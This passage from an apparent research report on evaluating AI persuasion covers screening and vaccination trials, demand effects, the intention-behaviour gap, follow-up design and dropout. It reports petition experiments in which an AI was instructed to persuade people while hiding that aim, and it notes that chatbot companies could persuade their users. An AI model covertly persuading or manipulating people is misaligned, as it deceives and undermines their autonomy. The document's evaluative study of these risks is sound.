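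A developer who wanted a reassuring figure, or a campaigner who wanted an alarming one, could search for a cutoff that produced it. Evaluators should first report the average difference in points, with its confidence interval. If they also want to count the people who cross a cutoff, they should choose it in advance and report the percentage who crossed it in each arm.

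## Stated intentions and actual behaviour

A well-analysed trial can estimate precisely how far a message changes people's ratings of their intention to have a test, but higher ratings prevent cancers only if more people then have the test. People may raise their rating without changing what they intend to do, perhaps to please the researchers, or they may sincerely intend to have a test and never get round to it.

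### Demand effects

Demand effects distort a comparison when they are stronger in one arm than in the other, as they probably are when one arm reads an argument for screening and the other reads a neutral story. The difference between two arms is

measured effect = real effect + demand effect in the message arm − demand effect in the comparison arm.

Suppose that reading any text in favour of screening raises people's stated intentions by 4 points, out of politeness. Comparing the AI with the story would then overstate the AI's effect by 4 points. A comparison with the expert page avoids this error because politeness raises both arms equally. Sehgal and colleagues make this point about their own trial and consider the comparison with the expert page more credible.

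The expert page raised intentions to take the stool test by 7.5 points compared with the story. Even if that increase was all politeness, and politeness was equally strong in every persuasive arm, the AI texts would still have had a real effect of 5 or 6 points. But politeness may have been stronger in the AI arms, because a pamphlet that urges people to get tested makes the researchers' hopes more obvious than a page of medical advice does, and people may find it harder to disappoint a chatbot after a friendly six-minute conversation. Part of the AI's lead over the expert page could therefore be a demand effect too.

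The colonoscopy ratings offer a rough check on how much of the gain was politeness. Moving a slider takes almost no effort, so people who only wanted to please would presumably have raised both ratings. The AI arms gained about 13 points on the stool test but only about 5 on colonoscopy. This suggests that politeness accounts for no more than about 5 of the 13 points, unless people noticed that the pamphlets favoured the stool test, or the messages made some of them less willing to have a colonoscopy.

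A rating can also be sincere without being an intention. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, define an intention as a self-instruction or decision to act. Participants in the colorectal trial rated how likely they were to have each test, which is a forecast. Someone who wants a colonoscopy but can't afford one may answer 10, and someone who hasn't decided may answer 45 because the test sounds easier than they thought.

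### How large are demand effects?

Researchers can measure demand effects by telling some participants what the study is meant to show. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this with five well-known designs from political science. In one, people read a news article about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally, and one version of the article stressed the group's constitutional right to hold it. Before the experiments, a random subset of participants got either a hint about the purpose or an outright statement of the hypothesis. In some versions of the test, different groups heard opposite predictions.

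If participants try to give researchers the results they want, effects should be larger among those who know the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson found that they were no larger on average across five online surveys, with more than 12,000 respondents and 28,000 responses. The researchers also offered some participants money for answering as expected. This changed the results of some experiments but made no detectable difference when all the experiments were pooled.

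In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, the economists de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the recent evidence and reach a similar view. They conclude that the potential impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) relays a less comforting explanation from a researcher named Sood, that participants may not respond to the hypothesis because they aren't paying attention. If so, the reassurance applies less to a trial that holds people's attention. The colorectal trial kept everyone on the material for at least three minutes, and more than 95% of people in each reading arm said they had read it carefully, though they may have said so to be polite.

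Caution is also needed because a persuasive pamphlet already reveals the hypothesis, so telling its readers what the researchers expect may add little. A better test pushes people in both directions. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) developed this approach in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, using seven experiments with about 19,000 participants and eleven standard economic games. They deliberately created demand effects and used the results to estimate the range of what participants would have done without them.

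In an invented example, the researchers in a screening trial tell half of each arm that they expect high ratings and the other half that they expect low ones. The two halves average 35 and 31 after the story, and 48 and 43 after the AI message. If the rating without any demand effect lies between the two figures in each arm, the message's real effect is at least 43 − 35 = 8 points and at most 48 − 31 = 17. The method assumes that the explicit instruction shifts ratings at least as much as people's own guesses about what the researchers expect. An evaluator could use it in only a small part of a trial.

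Asking the same question twice within a few minutes may also hint at what the researchers want, or make people stick to their first answer to stay consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found little sign of such distortion and recommended asking before and after whenever possible. But *repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that their conclusion is based on six experiments with convenience samples of fairly professional respondents. Baseline adjustment is too useful to give up because of this risk. Sehgal and colleagues already ran a separate prescreening survey, and a repeat of the trial could collect the first ratings in that survey.

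### What a study of willing people can show

To support their use of intentions, Sehgal and colleagues cite an English study in which 79.9% of people who intended to have a screening test went on to have it. The test was flexible sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel with a camera. Researchers sent a questionnaire to 4,330 people aged 54 who were due to be invited for screening, and 1,578 replied. Of those who answered the question about intention, 91% said they would definitely or probably go. The researchers could verify attendance for 922 of the people who said this, and 737 of them had gone.

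If a message persuades 100 people to say they intend to have a test, we can't assume that about 80 of them will have one. The English participants had an invitation on its way, whereas the Americans in the colorectal trial had to arrange a test themselves, and some had gone without one for decades. Also, most of the Americans who rated themselves unlikely to have a stool test before reading the AI message still did so afterwards, so they would not have counted as intenders in the English study.

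Even in England, the figure doesn't show how much the intention affected attendance. We would at least need to know how many people went despite saying they wouldn't. People who intend to go of their own accord also differ from people who need persuading. Suppose 50 organised people all say they will go and 40 of them (80%) do, while 50 disorganised people all say they won't and 5 of them do. A pamphlet then persuades 20 of the disorganised people to say yes, without making them more organised. If we applied the 80% rate to these 20 people, we would predict 16 more attendances, but attendance wouldn't change.

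Sheeran and Webb (2016) note in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that how well a factor predicts behaviour doesn't tell us how much behaviour changes when someone manipulates that factor. In the English study, deprived people who intended to go had much lower odds of attending, and a persuasive message doesn't reduce deprivation.

### What happens when experiments raise intentions

To test whether changing intentions changes behaviour, experiments raise intentions in one randomly chosen group and then compare what that group and a control group do. Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 such tests in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. Conner and Norman describe two similar later reviews, by Rhodes and Dickau on physical activity and by McDermott and colleagues on physical activity and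 healthy eating.

| Review | Experiments | Change in intention (d) | Change in behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

On these figures, between a third and two-thirds of a change in intention carries over to behaviour, which is probably too optimistic for a pamphlet. Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments that did not raise intentions significantly. Intentions rose by only 0.07 in these experiments, but behaviour still changed by 0.20. Conner and Norman explain that many of these programmes probably also worked in other ways, such as by making people more confident that they could act.

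Compared with the 15 unsuccessful experiments, the 47 successful ones raised intentions by an extra 0.59 and behaviour by an extra 0.16. By this rough measure, about 27% of a change in intention carries over to behaviour, compared with 55% if we divide 0.36 by 0.66. The two sets of experiments may differ in other ways, so neither figure is exact. But experiments that raised intentions more did tend to change behaviour more (the correlation was 0.57), so intentions are still a useful guide to behaviour.

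In the colorectal trial, the chatbot's 13.8-point gain on the stool test is 0.42 of the full standard deviation of the first ratings. If between 27% and 55% of that gain carried over into behaviour, and 10% of people would have had the test anyway, the chatbot would lead to roughly 2 to 4 more tests per 100 people than the neutral story. On the same assumptions, the AI's lead over the expert page would amount to one or two more tests per 100 people. A health service might well find that worthwhile, since an extra message costs almost nothing, but it is much less than a 13-point gain suggests.

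### Two vaccination trials

Two COVID-19 studies measured both intentions and recorded vaccinations. In *Financial Incentives and Other Nudges Do Not Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations*, Chang, Jacobson and colleagues (2021) recruited unvaccinated members of a public health insurance plan in California when vaccines were plentiful. Only some of them watched a short video. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of getting vaccinated within 30 days, and the researchers checked the state's immunisation registry to see who had been vaccinated.

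A video in which doctors explained that the vaccines were safe raised this rating by 5.5 points, and one about the dangers of staying unvaccinated raised it by 8.6. Neither video detectably raised vaccination. People who saw no video put their chances at 34% on average, but only about 9% of the control group got vaccinated. The starting point and spread of the ratings were very close to those for the stool test in the colorectal trial, so the ratings in that trial may also be a poor guide to behaviour.

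Still, the trial doesn't prove that the new intentions had no effect on vaccination. Among all respondents, a rating 10 points higher went with a vaccination rate only 1.5 percentage points higher. At that ratio, the more effective video would have raised vaccination by 1.3 points, a gain the trial couldn't rule out because its 95% interval extended to 1.6. The same ratio would turn a 13-point gain in the colorectal trial into about 2 more tests per 100 people, at the bottom of the range above. The trial also can't show whether viewers were just being polite or meant what they said and didn't act on it.

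Jensen, Ayers and Koskan (2022) report more encouraging results in *Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions*. They found that videos raised intentions and that intentions predicted later vaccination. But these two findings don't show that the videos increased vaccination, because the people who got vaccinated may mostly have been the ones who had intended to all along.

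The second study suggests that intentions can also mislead researchers about which message is better. In *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, Dai, Saccardo and colleagues (2021) randomised 93,354 patients of UCLA Health, a Californian health system, to receive a text-message reminder or nothing. Within four weeks, 13.9% of those without a reminder had a first dose at UCLA Health, and the reminder raised this by 3.6 percentage points. Some reminders told patients to "claim your dose", to make them feel that the vaccine was already theirs. Others linked to a two-minute video about COVID-19 and the vaccines.

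Dai and colleagues showed the same reminders to 3,181 people in online experiments and asked how likely they would be to book. The results were the reverse of those for actual bookings.

| Addition to the reminder | Stated intention online | Vaccination in the field |
|---|---|---|
| "Claim your dose" wording | No detectable effect | 1.1 points higher |
| Link to a video | Slightly higher | No detectable effect |

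A researcher who had relied on the online experiments would have picked the video and dropped the wording that worked. The results differed partly because online participants had to watch the video, while fewer than 21% of the patients chose to. Even a video that persuaded its viewers would therefore have had little effect on the average patient. The patients, whose average age was 73, were also much older than most of the online participants. Dai and colleagues suggest that people may not foresee how the wording will motivate them, in which case asking about their intentions wouldn't reveal its effect.

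### Petitions, signatures and attitudes

The vaccination studies used fixed messages written by people. The best evidence on how language models affect behaviour comes from politics. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants rated their support for a real petition and for the organisation behind it, then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. In the treatment arms, the AI tried to persuade participants to sign and was instructed not to reveal that aim. In the control arm, it discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

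People who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click to sign. They could stop at any point, and only those who finished were counted as having signed. The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

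The AI affected other behaviour as well. In the first experiment, it led people to give the organisation an extra 4.9% of a cash bonus, or about 8 pence. People could also raise money for the organisation by clicking up to 100 times, but the AI produced only 2.3 more clicks. That result depended partly on the petition about child poverty. The AI's influence may fade as a task becomes more tedious, though one weak result is thin evidence for this.

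Demand effects can influence real signatures too, since someone who is being paid to take part may sign to please the researchers. But giving a campaign your name and email address is a bigger commitment than moving a slider. These results, together with the real donations that AI raised in the experiment with canvassers, leave little doubt that a language model can change what people do, at least when the action is small and can be taken straight away.

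### Would the more persuasive AI also get more signatures?

The petition study found near-zero correlations (0.05 and 0.18) between shifting support and winning signatures, but both are based on very few conditions. The second is based on only eight persuasion strategies, and a rough calculation suggests the true correlation for them could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.8.

Noise also pulls such correlations towards zero, because chance differences in signatures are unrelated to anything else. Each strategy had only about 1,000 participants, so if all eight had been equally good at winning signatures, chance alone would typically have spread their estimates over about 4 percentage points. The actual spread was 7.5 points, so the strategies did differ, but much of their apparent ranking is due to chance.

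Comparing prompts directly gives firmer evidence. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give information about the issue shifted support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts. But signatures rose by about 12 points with the information prompt and 13 with the mixture. In the second experiment, the information strategy was again among the best at shifting support, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies.

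| Strategy in the second experiment | Gain in signatures |
|---|---|
| Free choice from all the strategies | 23.7 points |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | 20.6 points |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 points |

The information prompt was also the most persuasive in the Levers study, and it was the prompt with which models beat debaters and canvassers on policy questions. An evaluator who chose it for a trial of behaviour because of those results would have underestimated what the models could do. The underestimate would have been moderate, because even the worst strategy worked well.

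Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI shifted support mainly among people who had not already backed the petition, but gained extra signatures mainly from those who had. Similarly, someone might rate their chance of having a cancer screening test at 90 out of 100 yet have put it off for years. A good message might finally get them to order a kit, but their rating could hardly rise, so a trial that measured only intentions would miss the effect.

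The petition study measured attitudes, meaning support for a petition and an organisation, and never asked people how likely they were to sign. It is therefore weak evidence that health intentions are unrelated to health behaviour. In the studies that Conner and Norman summarise, intentions correlate more strongly with later behaviour across people (0.42) than attitudes do (0.30). Signing a petition on the spot is also easier than collecting a stool sample at home or preparing for a colonoscopy. Ranking models by screening intentions might well give the same order as ranking them by completed tests, but nobody has yet run a trial to find out.

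The choice of outcome could affect comparisons between AI and people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments. In that analysis, AI did worse than people at changing intentions but about equally well at changing behaviour. The experiments covered many kinds of AI, so the result may not hold for current models. If it does, a trial that measured only intentions would understate how well AI changes behaviour compared with people.

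### Behavioural outcomes that a health trial could afford

The petition study suggests an inexpensive design for screening. At the end of the survey, researchers could offer every participant a stool-test kit, with a link to order it, and measure whether they completed the order. As with the petitions, personal details could go straight to the supplier, which would tell the researchers only which anonymous participant numbers were linked to an order.

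Ordering a kit is one of several options.

| Outcome | Wait | Main costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a kit | Minutes | Kits and postage for those who order, and medical follow-up | Whether people use the kit |
| Returning the kit | Weeks | The same, plus laboratory analysis | Tests obtained elsewhere |
| Booking an appointment | Days | A partner clinic with online booking | Missed appointments and bookings elsewhere |
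| Linked medical records | Months | Consent, data agreements and recruitment through a health system or insurer | Tests outside those records |
| Asking people later | Months | Payment for a second survey | People who don't reply, and untrue answers |

The trial would pay only for the kits that people order, which limits what they add to the budget. Suppose that recruiting a participant costs $5 and supplying a kit costs $30 (both prices are invented). If 15% of participants order one, the kits add $4.50 per participant and nearly double the cost of the trial. That is affordable for a study of a thousand people. Medical follow-up would be harder to provide, because somebody has to deal with abnormal results and arrange a colonoscopy for people who need one. A trial could avoid this by sending people to an existing screening service, but ordering a kit would then be less convenient.

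Returning the kit is a better outcome to measure than ordering it. In *Demographic, social cognitive and social ecological predictors of intention and participation*, Gregory, Wilson and colleagues (2011) surveyed 376 Australians aged 50 to 74 and then invited them to complete a stool test. Five factors predicted whether people intended to take part, but only two predicted whether they did, which is another reason to record both intention and participation.

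Bookings are a good substitute for attendance if people keep their appointments. Only about 10% of the patients in Dai and colleagues' trial missed theirs. In bowel screening, bookings are a better measure for colonoscopy than for the stool test, which needs no appointment.

Linked records come closest to showing what a health service wants to know, but they are hard to combine with an anonymous online panel. Chang and colleagues recruited from a single insurance plan and obtained consent to use health records before the survey began. That order is worth copying because the message then can't influence who agrees to the linkage. The records should also cover more than one provider. In Dai and colleagues' trial, the reminder raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 3.6 percentage points but vaccinations at any provider by only 2.1 points, so some of the patients it brought in would otherwise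 have gone elsewhere.

The biggest cost is usually the number of participants. For an outcome that people either do or don't do, the number needed in each arm for 80% power is about

2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who act in the two arms.

| Share who act in each arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 10% and 14% | 1,000 |
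| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 |

The effect in the first row is plausible for ordering a kit on the spot if the AI is anywhere near as effective as it was with petitions, and a trial only slightly larger than Sehgal and colleagues' could detect it. The middle rows match the rough estimate of 2 to 4 more completed tests per 100 people. The last row shows how large a trial it could take to confirm that an AI message leads to more completed tests than an expert page, or that one model's messages work better than another's.

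Ordering a test kit is therefore the most practical main outcome for an evaluation of persuasive capability, with the intention rating as a second outcome. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies also included behavioural tasks. If the budget allows, the evaluator can track whether a few thousand people complete the test, and find out how many orders, and how many points on the rating scale, it takes to produce one completed test.

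## Short exposure and how long effects last

Everyone in the colorectal trial had to spend at least three minutes with their material, and they rated their intentions again immediately afterwards. A patient who gets a leaflet in the post can throw it away unread. One who reads it may then hear a friend's objections, get a second leaflet, or forget it. Most trials of AI persuasion leave out these possibilities. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that most of this research enforces exposure, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most studies use one-off scenarios.

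### Forty-five days after a chat about HPV

An overlapping team did follow participants up in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain from March 2025. Each had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine but had not, or might not have, received it. On average, parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within 12 months at 27 out of 100. The researchers collected this rating about a week before showing parents any material, to reduce demand effects.

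Parents in one arm got no message, and those in another read government information about the vaccine for at least three minutes. Parents in the other two arms chatted for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The default chatbot wrote in the model's usual style, while the conversational one kept to three sentences per message and wrote less than half as much.

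Immediately afterwards, intentions were higher with all three than with no message. Cohen's d was 0.53 for the government materials, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational one. The trial's full manuscript, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), also reports the effects in points, shown here with 95% intervals.

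| Arm | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government materials | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) |
| Default chatbot | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |

At 45 days, neither chatbot differed significantly from the control, while the materials still had a modest effect. Guntuku, who worked on both trials, says in Penn LDI's *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation* that the materials' "effect actually lasted longer".

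The trial gives only weak support for that. At 45 days the materials were 2.2 points ahead of the default chatbot and 2.9 ahead of the conversational one, and neither difference is significant. The default chatbot's effect only just missed significance (*p* = 0.053). By that stage the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 5.4 points or more, so it could easily have missed a default chatbot effect of 4.9 points, which is 40% of the initial effect. The chatbots' effects clearly shrank but may not have disappeared.

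No arm significantly raised reported vaccination either. All the estimates were in the direction of more vaccination, though, and the interval for the default chatbot runs from slightly lower odds than in the control arm to more than three times the odds. Parents reported only 82 vaccinations by day 45, and Sehgal and colleagues note that 45 days may be too short for intentions to lead to appointments.

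### A chatbot that parents could use for two weeks

A trial in Chinese schools had a more encouraging result. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. The participating parents all had daughters, mostly aged 12 to 15, who had not received or booked the HPV vaccine. For two weeks, parents in half the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot about the vaccine whenever they liked. The others got only the usual local promotion.

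By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot arm (92 of 1,294) had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% (25 of 1,377) in the control arm. After adjustment, parents with the chatbot were 3.85 times as likely to do so (95% interval 2.48 to 5.97). Most of these were bookings, with 75 bookings and 17 vaccinations in the chatbot arm and 24 bookings and 1 vaccination in the control arm. Official records confirmed the vaccinations, but the bookings were only self-reported.

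Hou and colleagues call this an intention-to-treat analysis, which normally keeps everyone in the arm they were assigned to. But they left out 633 parents, about 19% of each arm, mostly because the parents couldn't be followed up or their surveys didn't match. Even if none of those parents vaccinated or booked, the rates would be 5.7% and 1.5%, so the missing parents probably don't explain the result.

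The longer exposure may not explain the result, because the typical parent logged in only once and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, almost exactly the minimum in the other HPV trial. Parents who used the chatbot more than twice booked or vaccinated more often (9.2% against 4.5%), but they may have used it more because they were already planning to vaccinate and had more questions.

Several other differences could explain the contrast. Coordinators sent parents in the chatbot arm the link every four days but sent the control arm no reminders. Hou and colleagues accept that the reminders may have raised interest by themselves. Class teachers had recruited the parents, which may have made the chatbot seem more trustworthy than one in a paid survey. The chatbot could also draw on information about where to get the vaccine and how to book it.

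The most important difference may be the parents' initial willingness to vaccinate. About 74% of those in the chatbot arm were already willing, so many needed prompting more than persuasion. The chatbot did not detectably change willingness, which fell slightly in both arms, but 49% of parents who had it consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. Similarly, in the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI won extra signatures mainly from people who already supported the petition.

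The two trials also measured different outcomes. Sehgal and colleagues asked about completed vaccinations, while the other trial measured bookings. Booking a vaccination is easier than completing one, and parents who wanted the version of the vaccine that covers the most strains could wait half a year or longer for it.

The contrast is therefore weak evidence about whether longer exposure works better. A third arm in the Chinese trial, with the same reminders but a link to a leaflet instead of the chatbot, would have shown how much the chatbot itself contributed.

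### How much persuasion survives

Political trials also suggest that much of AI's persuasive effect fades within weeks but some lasts. In the Levers study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants in the United States should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Its arguments immediately raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later the effect was 0.21 points, or 57% of the original. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case retained 56% of its effect.

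However, the figure depends on how researchers score the answers. When Chen and colleagues counted the people who supported the lower fees, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, or 38% of the original.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI with debaters and canvassers, reports the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from its three policy experiments rated their attitudes again, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead over them was down to 1.5 points. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

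The researchers argue that demand effects can hardly explain an effect that lasts for months. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained. But their argument doesn't show that the other 11 points reflected real persuasion, because politeness and real persuasion could both have worn off.

### Planning a follow-up

The HPV trial's effects fell sharply in the first 15 days and then hardly changed for a month. If the effects of other health messages follow the same pattern, a survey after two weeks and another after six or more would be more useful than several in the first two weeks. The survey dates also need to suit the behaviour being measured. Someone may return a stool-test kit within two weeks, but most people need longer to arrange a colonoscopy.

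The control arm has to answer every survey too, because opinions can drift without any persuasion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of about 50 people, the average shift towards the chatbot's position grew from 0.087 immediately after the chat to 0.158 two weeks later. The average shift after the neutral chat also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two chats grew only from 0.107 to 0.128.

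Researchers should decide in advance how to treat participants who have already done what the message recommends. A parent whose child has had the vaccine can't sensibly rate the chance of arranging it in the next year. Sehgal and colleagues gave these parents a score of 100. When they excluded these parents, the default chatbot's effect at 45 days fell from 3.7 points to 1.5. Exclusion is the worse choice for the main analysis because it removes the people on whom the message may have worked best.

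A follow-up also needs many more people than an immediate rating. In the HPV trial, the standard deviation left after baseline adjustment rose from about 25 points to about 34 at follow-up, because other things had changed people's minds in the meantime. With those figures, detecting an immediate effect of 10 points takes about 100 people per arm, while detecting a remaining effect of 4 points takes about 1,100. If 70% of participants return, the trial has to start with about 1,600 per arm.

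### People who don't come back

In the HPV trial, 71% of the control arm answered the survey at 45 days, compared with 64% of the default chatbot arm. More parents also left the first session after starting it in the chatbot arms (39 and 33) than in the control arm (11) or the materials arm (9). As in the colorectal trial, this uneven dropout could make the AI look more persuasive than it was.

Sehgal and colleagues used multiple imputation to keep all 1,297 parents in the main analysis. They filled in each missing rating 50 times with plausible values, based on the parent's other answers and on similar parents, then combined the 50 results. This works if the parents with missing ratings resemble those who stayed and whose other answers were similar. When they analysed only the 930 parents who had complete immediate ratings and passed every quality check, the immediate effects were one or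 two points smaller.

Another precaution is to compare the same people at both times. If the immediate effect is measured in everyone and the later effect only in those who returned, part of the apparent fading may be due to the change in who was measured. In the follow-up of the debater experiments, the researchers avoided this problem by recalculating the immediate effect using only the people who returned. They also gave more weight to the kinds of people who were under-represented and calculated how much differential dropout could affect the results.

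Lee bounds are one way to do that last calculation. In the HPV trial, the return rate was 7 percentage points higher in the control arm than in the default chatbot arm, so about a tenth of the control participants who returned would presumably not have done so if they had been given the chatbot. Nobody knows which ones they are, so the researcher estimates the effect twice, once without the tenth of returning control participants who gave the highest ratings and once without the tenth who gave the lowest. The two estimates give a range for the effect among people who would have returned in either arm, assuming the chatbot didn't bring back anyone who would otherwise have stayed away.

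### Reporting the share that remains

Suppose a message raises intentions by 10 points, and six weeks later the effect is 4 points. It has kept 4/10, or 40%, but both figures are estimates. If *E*₁ is the immediate effect, *E*₂ the later one and *R* = *E*₂/*E*₁ the retained share, the standard error of *R* is approximately

√(*s*₂² + *R*²*s*₁² − 2*R* × *r* × *s*₁ × *s*₂) / *E*₁,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of the two effects and *r* is the correlation between the two estimates. They are correlated because many of the same people contribute to both. With standard errors of 1.5 and 2 points and a correlation of 0.5, this gives √(4 + 0.36 − 1.2)/10, or about 0.18. The 95% interval for the retained share therefore runs from 5% to 75%. A report that gave only the 40% would hide the fact that the effect might have nearly vanished or mostly survived.

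In the HPV trial, the materials kept 44% of their effect at 45 days and the default chatbot kept 31%. If the correlation was again 0.5, the intervals are roughly 19% to 68% and 4% to 58%, so the trial can't show that one effect faded faster than the other.

Researchers should calculate the share of the effect that remains from the effects in points, not from Cohen's d. For the materials, d fell from 0.53 to 0.17. The resulting share of 32% is too low, because some of the fall in d came from dividing by a larger standard deviation at follow-up. When the immediate effect is close to zero, the share is meaningless, and researchers should report just the two effects.

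### Would anyone choose to read it?

Critics of compulsory exposure argue that it overstates real influence because persuaders must first win people's attention. Chen and colleagues tested this by placing an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. It reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If a conversation shifts participants by 10 points, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement is less than 0.1 points.

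Chen and colleagues also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video were shown as an advertisement that YouTube viewers can't skip. The median guess was 14%, but guesses ranged from 1% to 60%.

Their cost estimate depends heavily on such guesses. They put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. But they used the lowest guess, 1%, for the video and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the survey. With the median guess of 14%, the video would cost only about $7 per voter. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models outperform standard campaign advertisements, whereas the earlier chatbots only matched them, though any effect still depends on people talking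 to the model.

Real audiences also hear from the other side, which most trials prevent. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was politically biased reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot had less effect on all 60 political issues tested when people were first shown its instructions to persuade them. The estimated reduction was at least 2 points on each issue.

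On the other hand, people who choose to talk to a chatbot may be more interested than people who are paid to. Sehgal and colleagues make this argument about their trial, where parents spent about 70 seconds longer with the default chatbot than with the government materials. Participants in the Levers study could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but stayed for seven on average. This suggests that people will often continue a conversation once it has begun, but these participants were paid to start one, which is a large part of the difficulty in applying the result outside a trial.

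The objection about attention is strongest for a campaign that has to recruit strangers, and much weaker for a company that controls a chatbot people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and a company that used one to persuade its users would not need to advertise to reach them.

An evaluator can measure attention directly by randomly assigning who is offered the chatbot. Half the participants get a link, which they are free to ignore, and the evaluator compares everyone who got the link with everyone who did not. The Chinese trial came close to this design. Its difference of 5.3 percentage points is an average over all the parents offered the chatbot, about 81% of whom are known to have used it. Dividing 5.3 by 0.81 gives an effect of about 6.5 points on those users, but this assumes that the reminders had no effect of their own, which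 is doubtful. Without support from teachers and coordinators, the share of people using a chatbot would also be far lower than 81%.

### What repeated contact could add

The effect of a single conversation may also understate what a chatbot could do over months of use. Suppose that each conversation adds 10 points and that 40% of the accumulated effect remains when the next one takes place a month later. The effect would be 4 + 10 = 14 points after the second conversation and 15.6 after the third. It would eventually level off at about 16.7 points after each conversation, falling to about 6.7 just before the next. Monthly contact would therefore keep the effect from fading away.

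Later conversations probably add less than the 10 points assumed for each, since the best arguments may come first. In the quiz study, Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank with each question. But repetition could also build trust, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users get attached to them.

There is little direct evidence either way. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) links repeated exposure to manipulative messages with lower rates of recovery from their effects, but the link may not be causal. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset of people who had four persuasive conversations with AI, a week apart, which could at least show how responses change over time. In a 28-day trial of daily chatbot use, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the support was better only when people chose it, but it shifted their preferences even when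 they had not. This suggests that compulsory use can be a poor guide to some effects and a better guide to others.

Researchers could isolate the effect of repetition by randomly assigning people to one persuasive conversation or four weekly ones. The single conversation should take place in the fourth week, after three weekly neutral chats, so that both groups have their last persuasive conversation at the same time. A control group would have four neutral chats. Everyone would give ratings immediately after the fourth conversation and again six weeks later. The difference between the two persuasive groups in the first ratings would show what the three extra conversations added, and the difference in the second would show how much of that lasted.

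Evaluations of persuasive capability should still start with compulsory exposure, because a trial in which 99% of people ignored the chatbot would reveal almost nothing about how well it can persuade the rest. A follow-up at about six weeks should be standard. Adding an optional offer of the chatbot and repeated conversations costs more, and is most worthwhile for models that many people already use every day.

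## Repeating the trial for each new model

A developer that releases several models a year needs a trial it can repeat. If the second round shows a larger effect than the first, the new model may be more persuasive, but something else may also have changed between the rounds.

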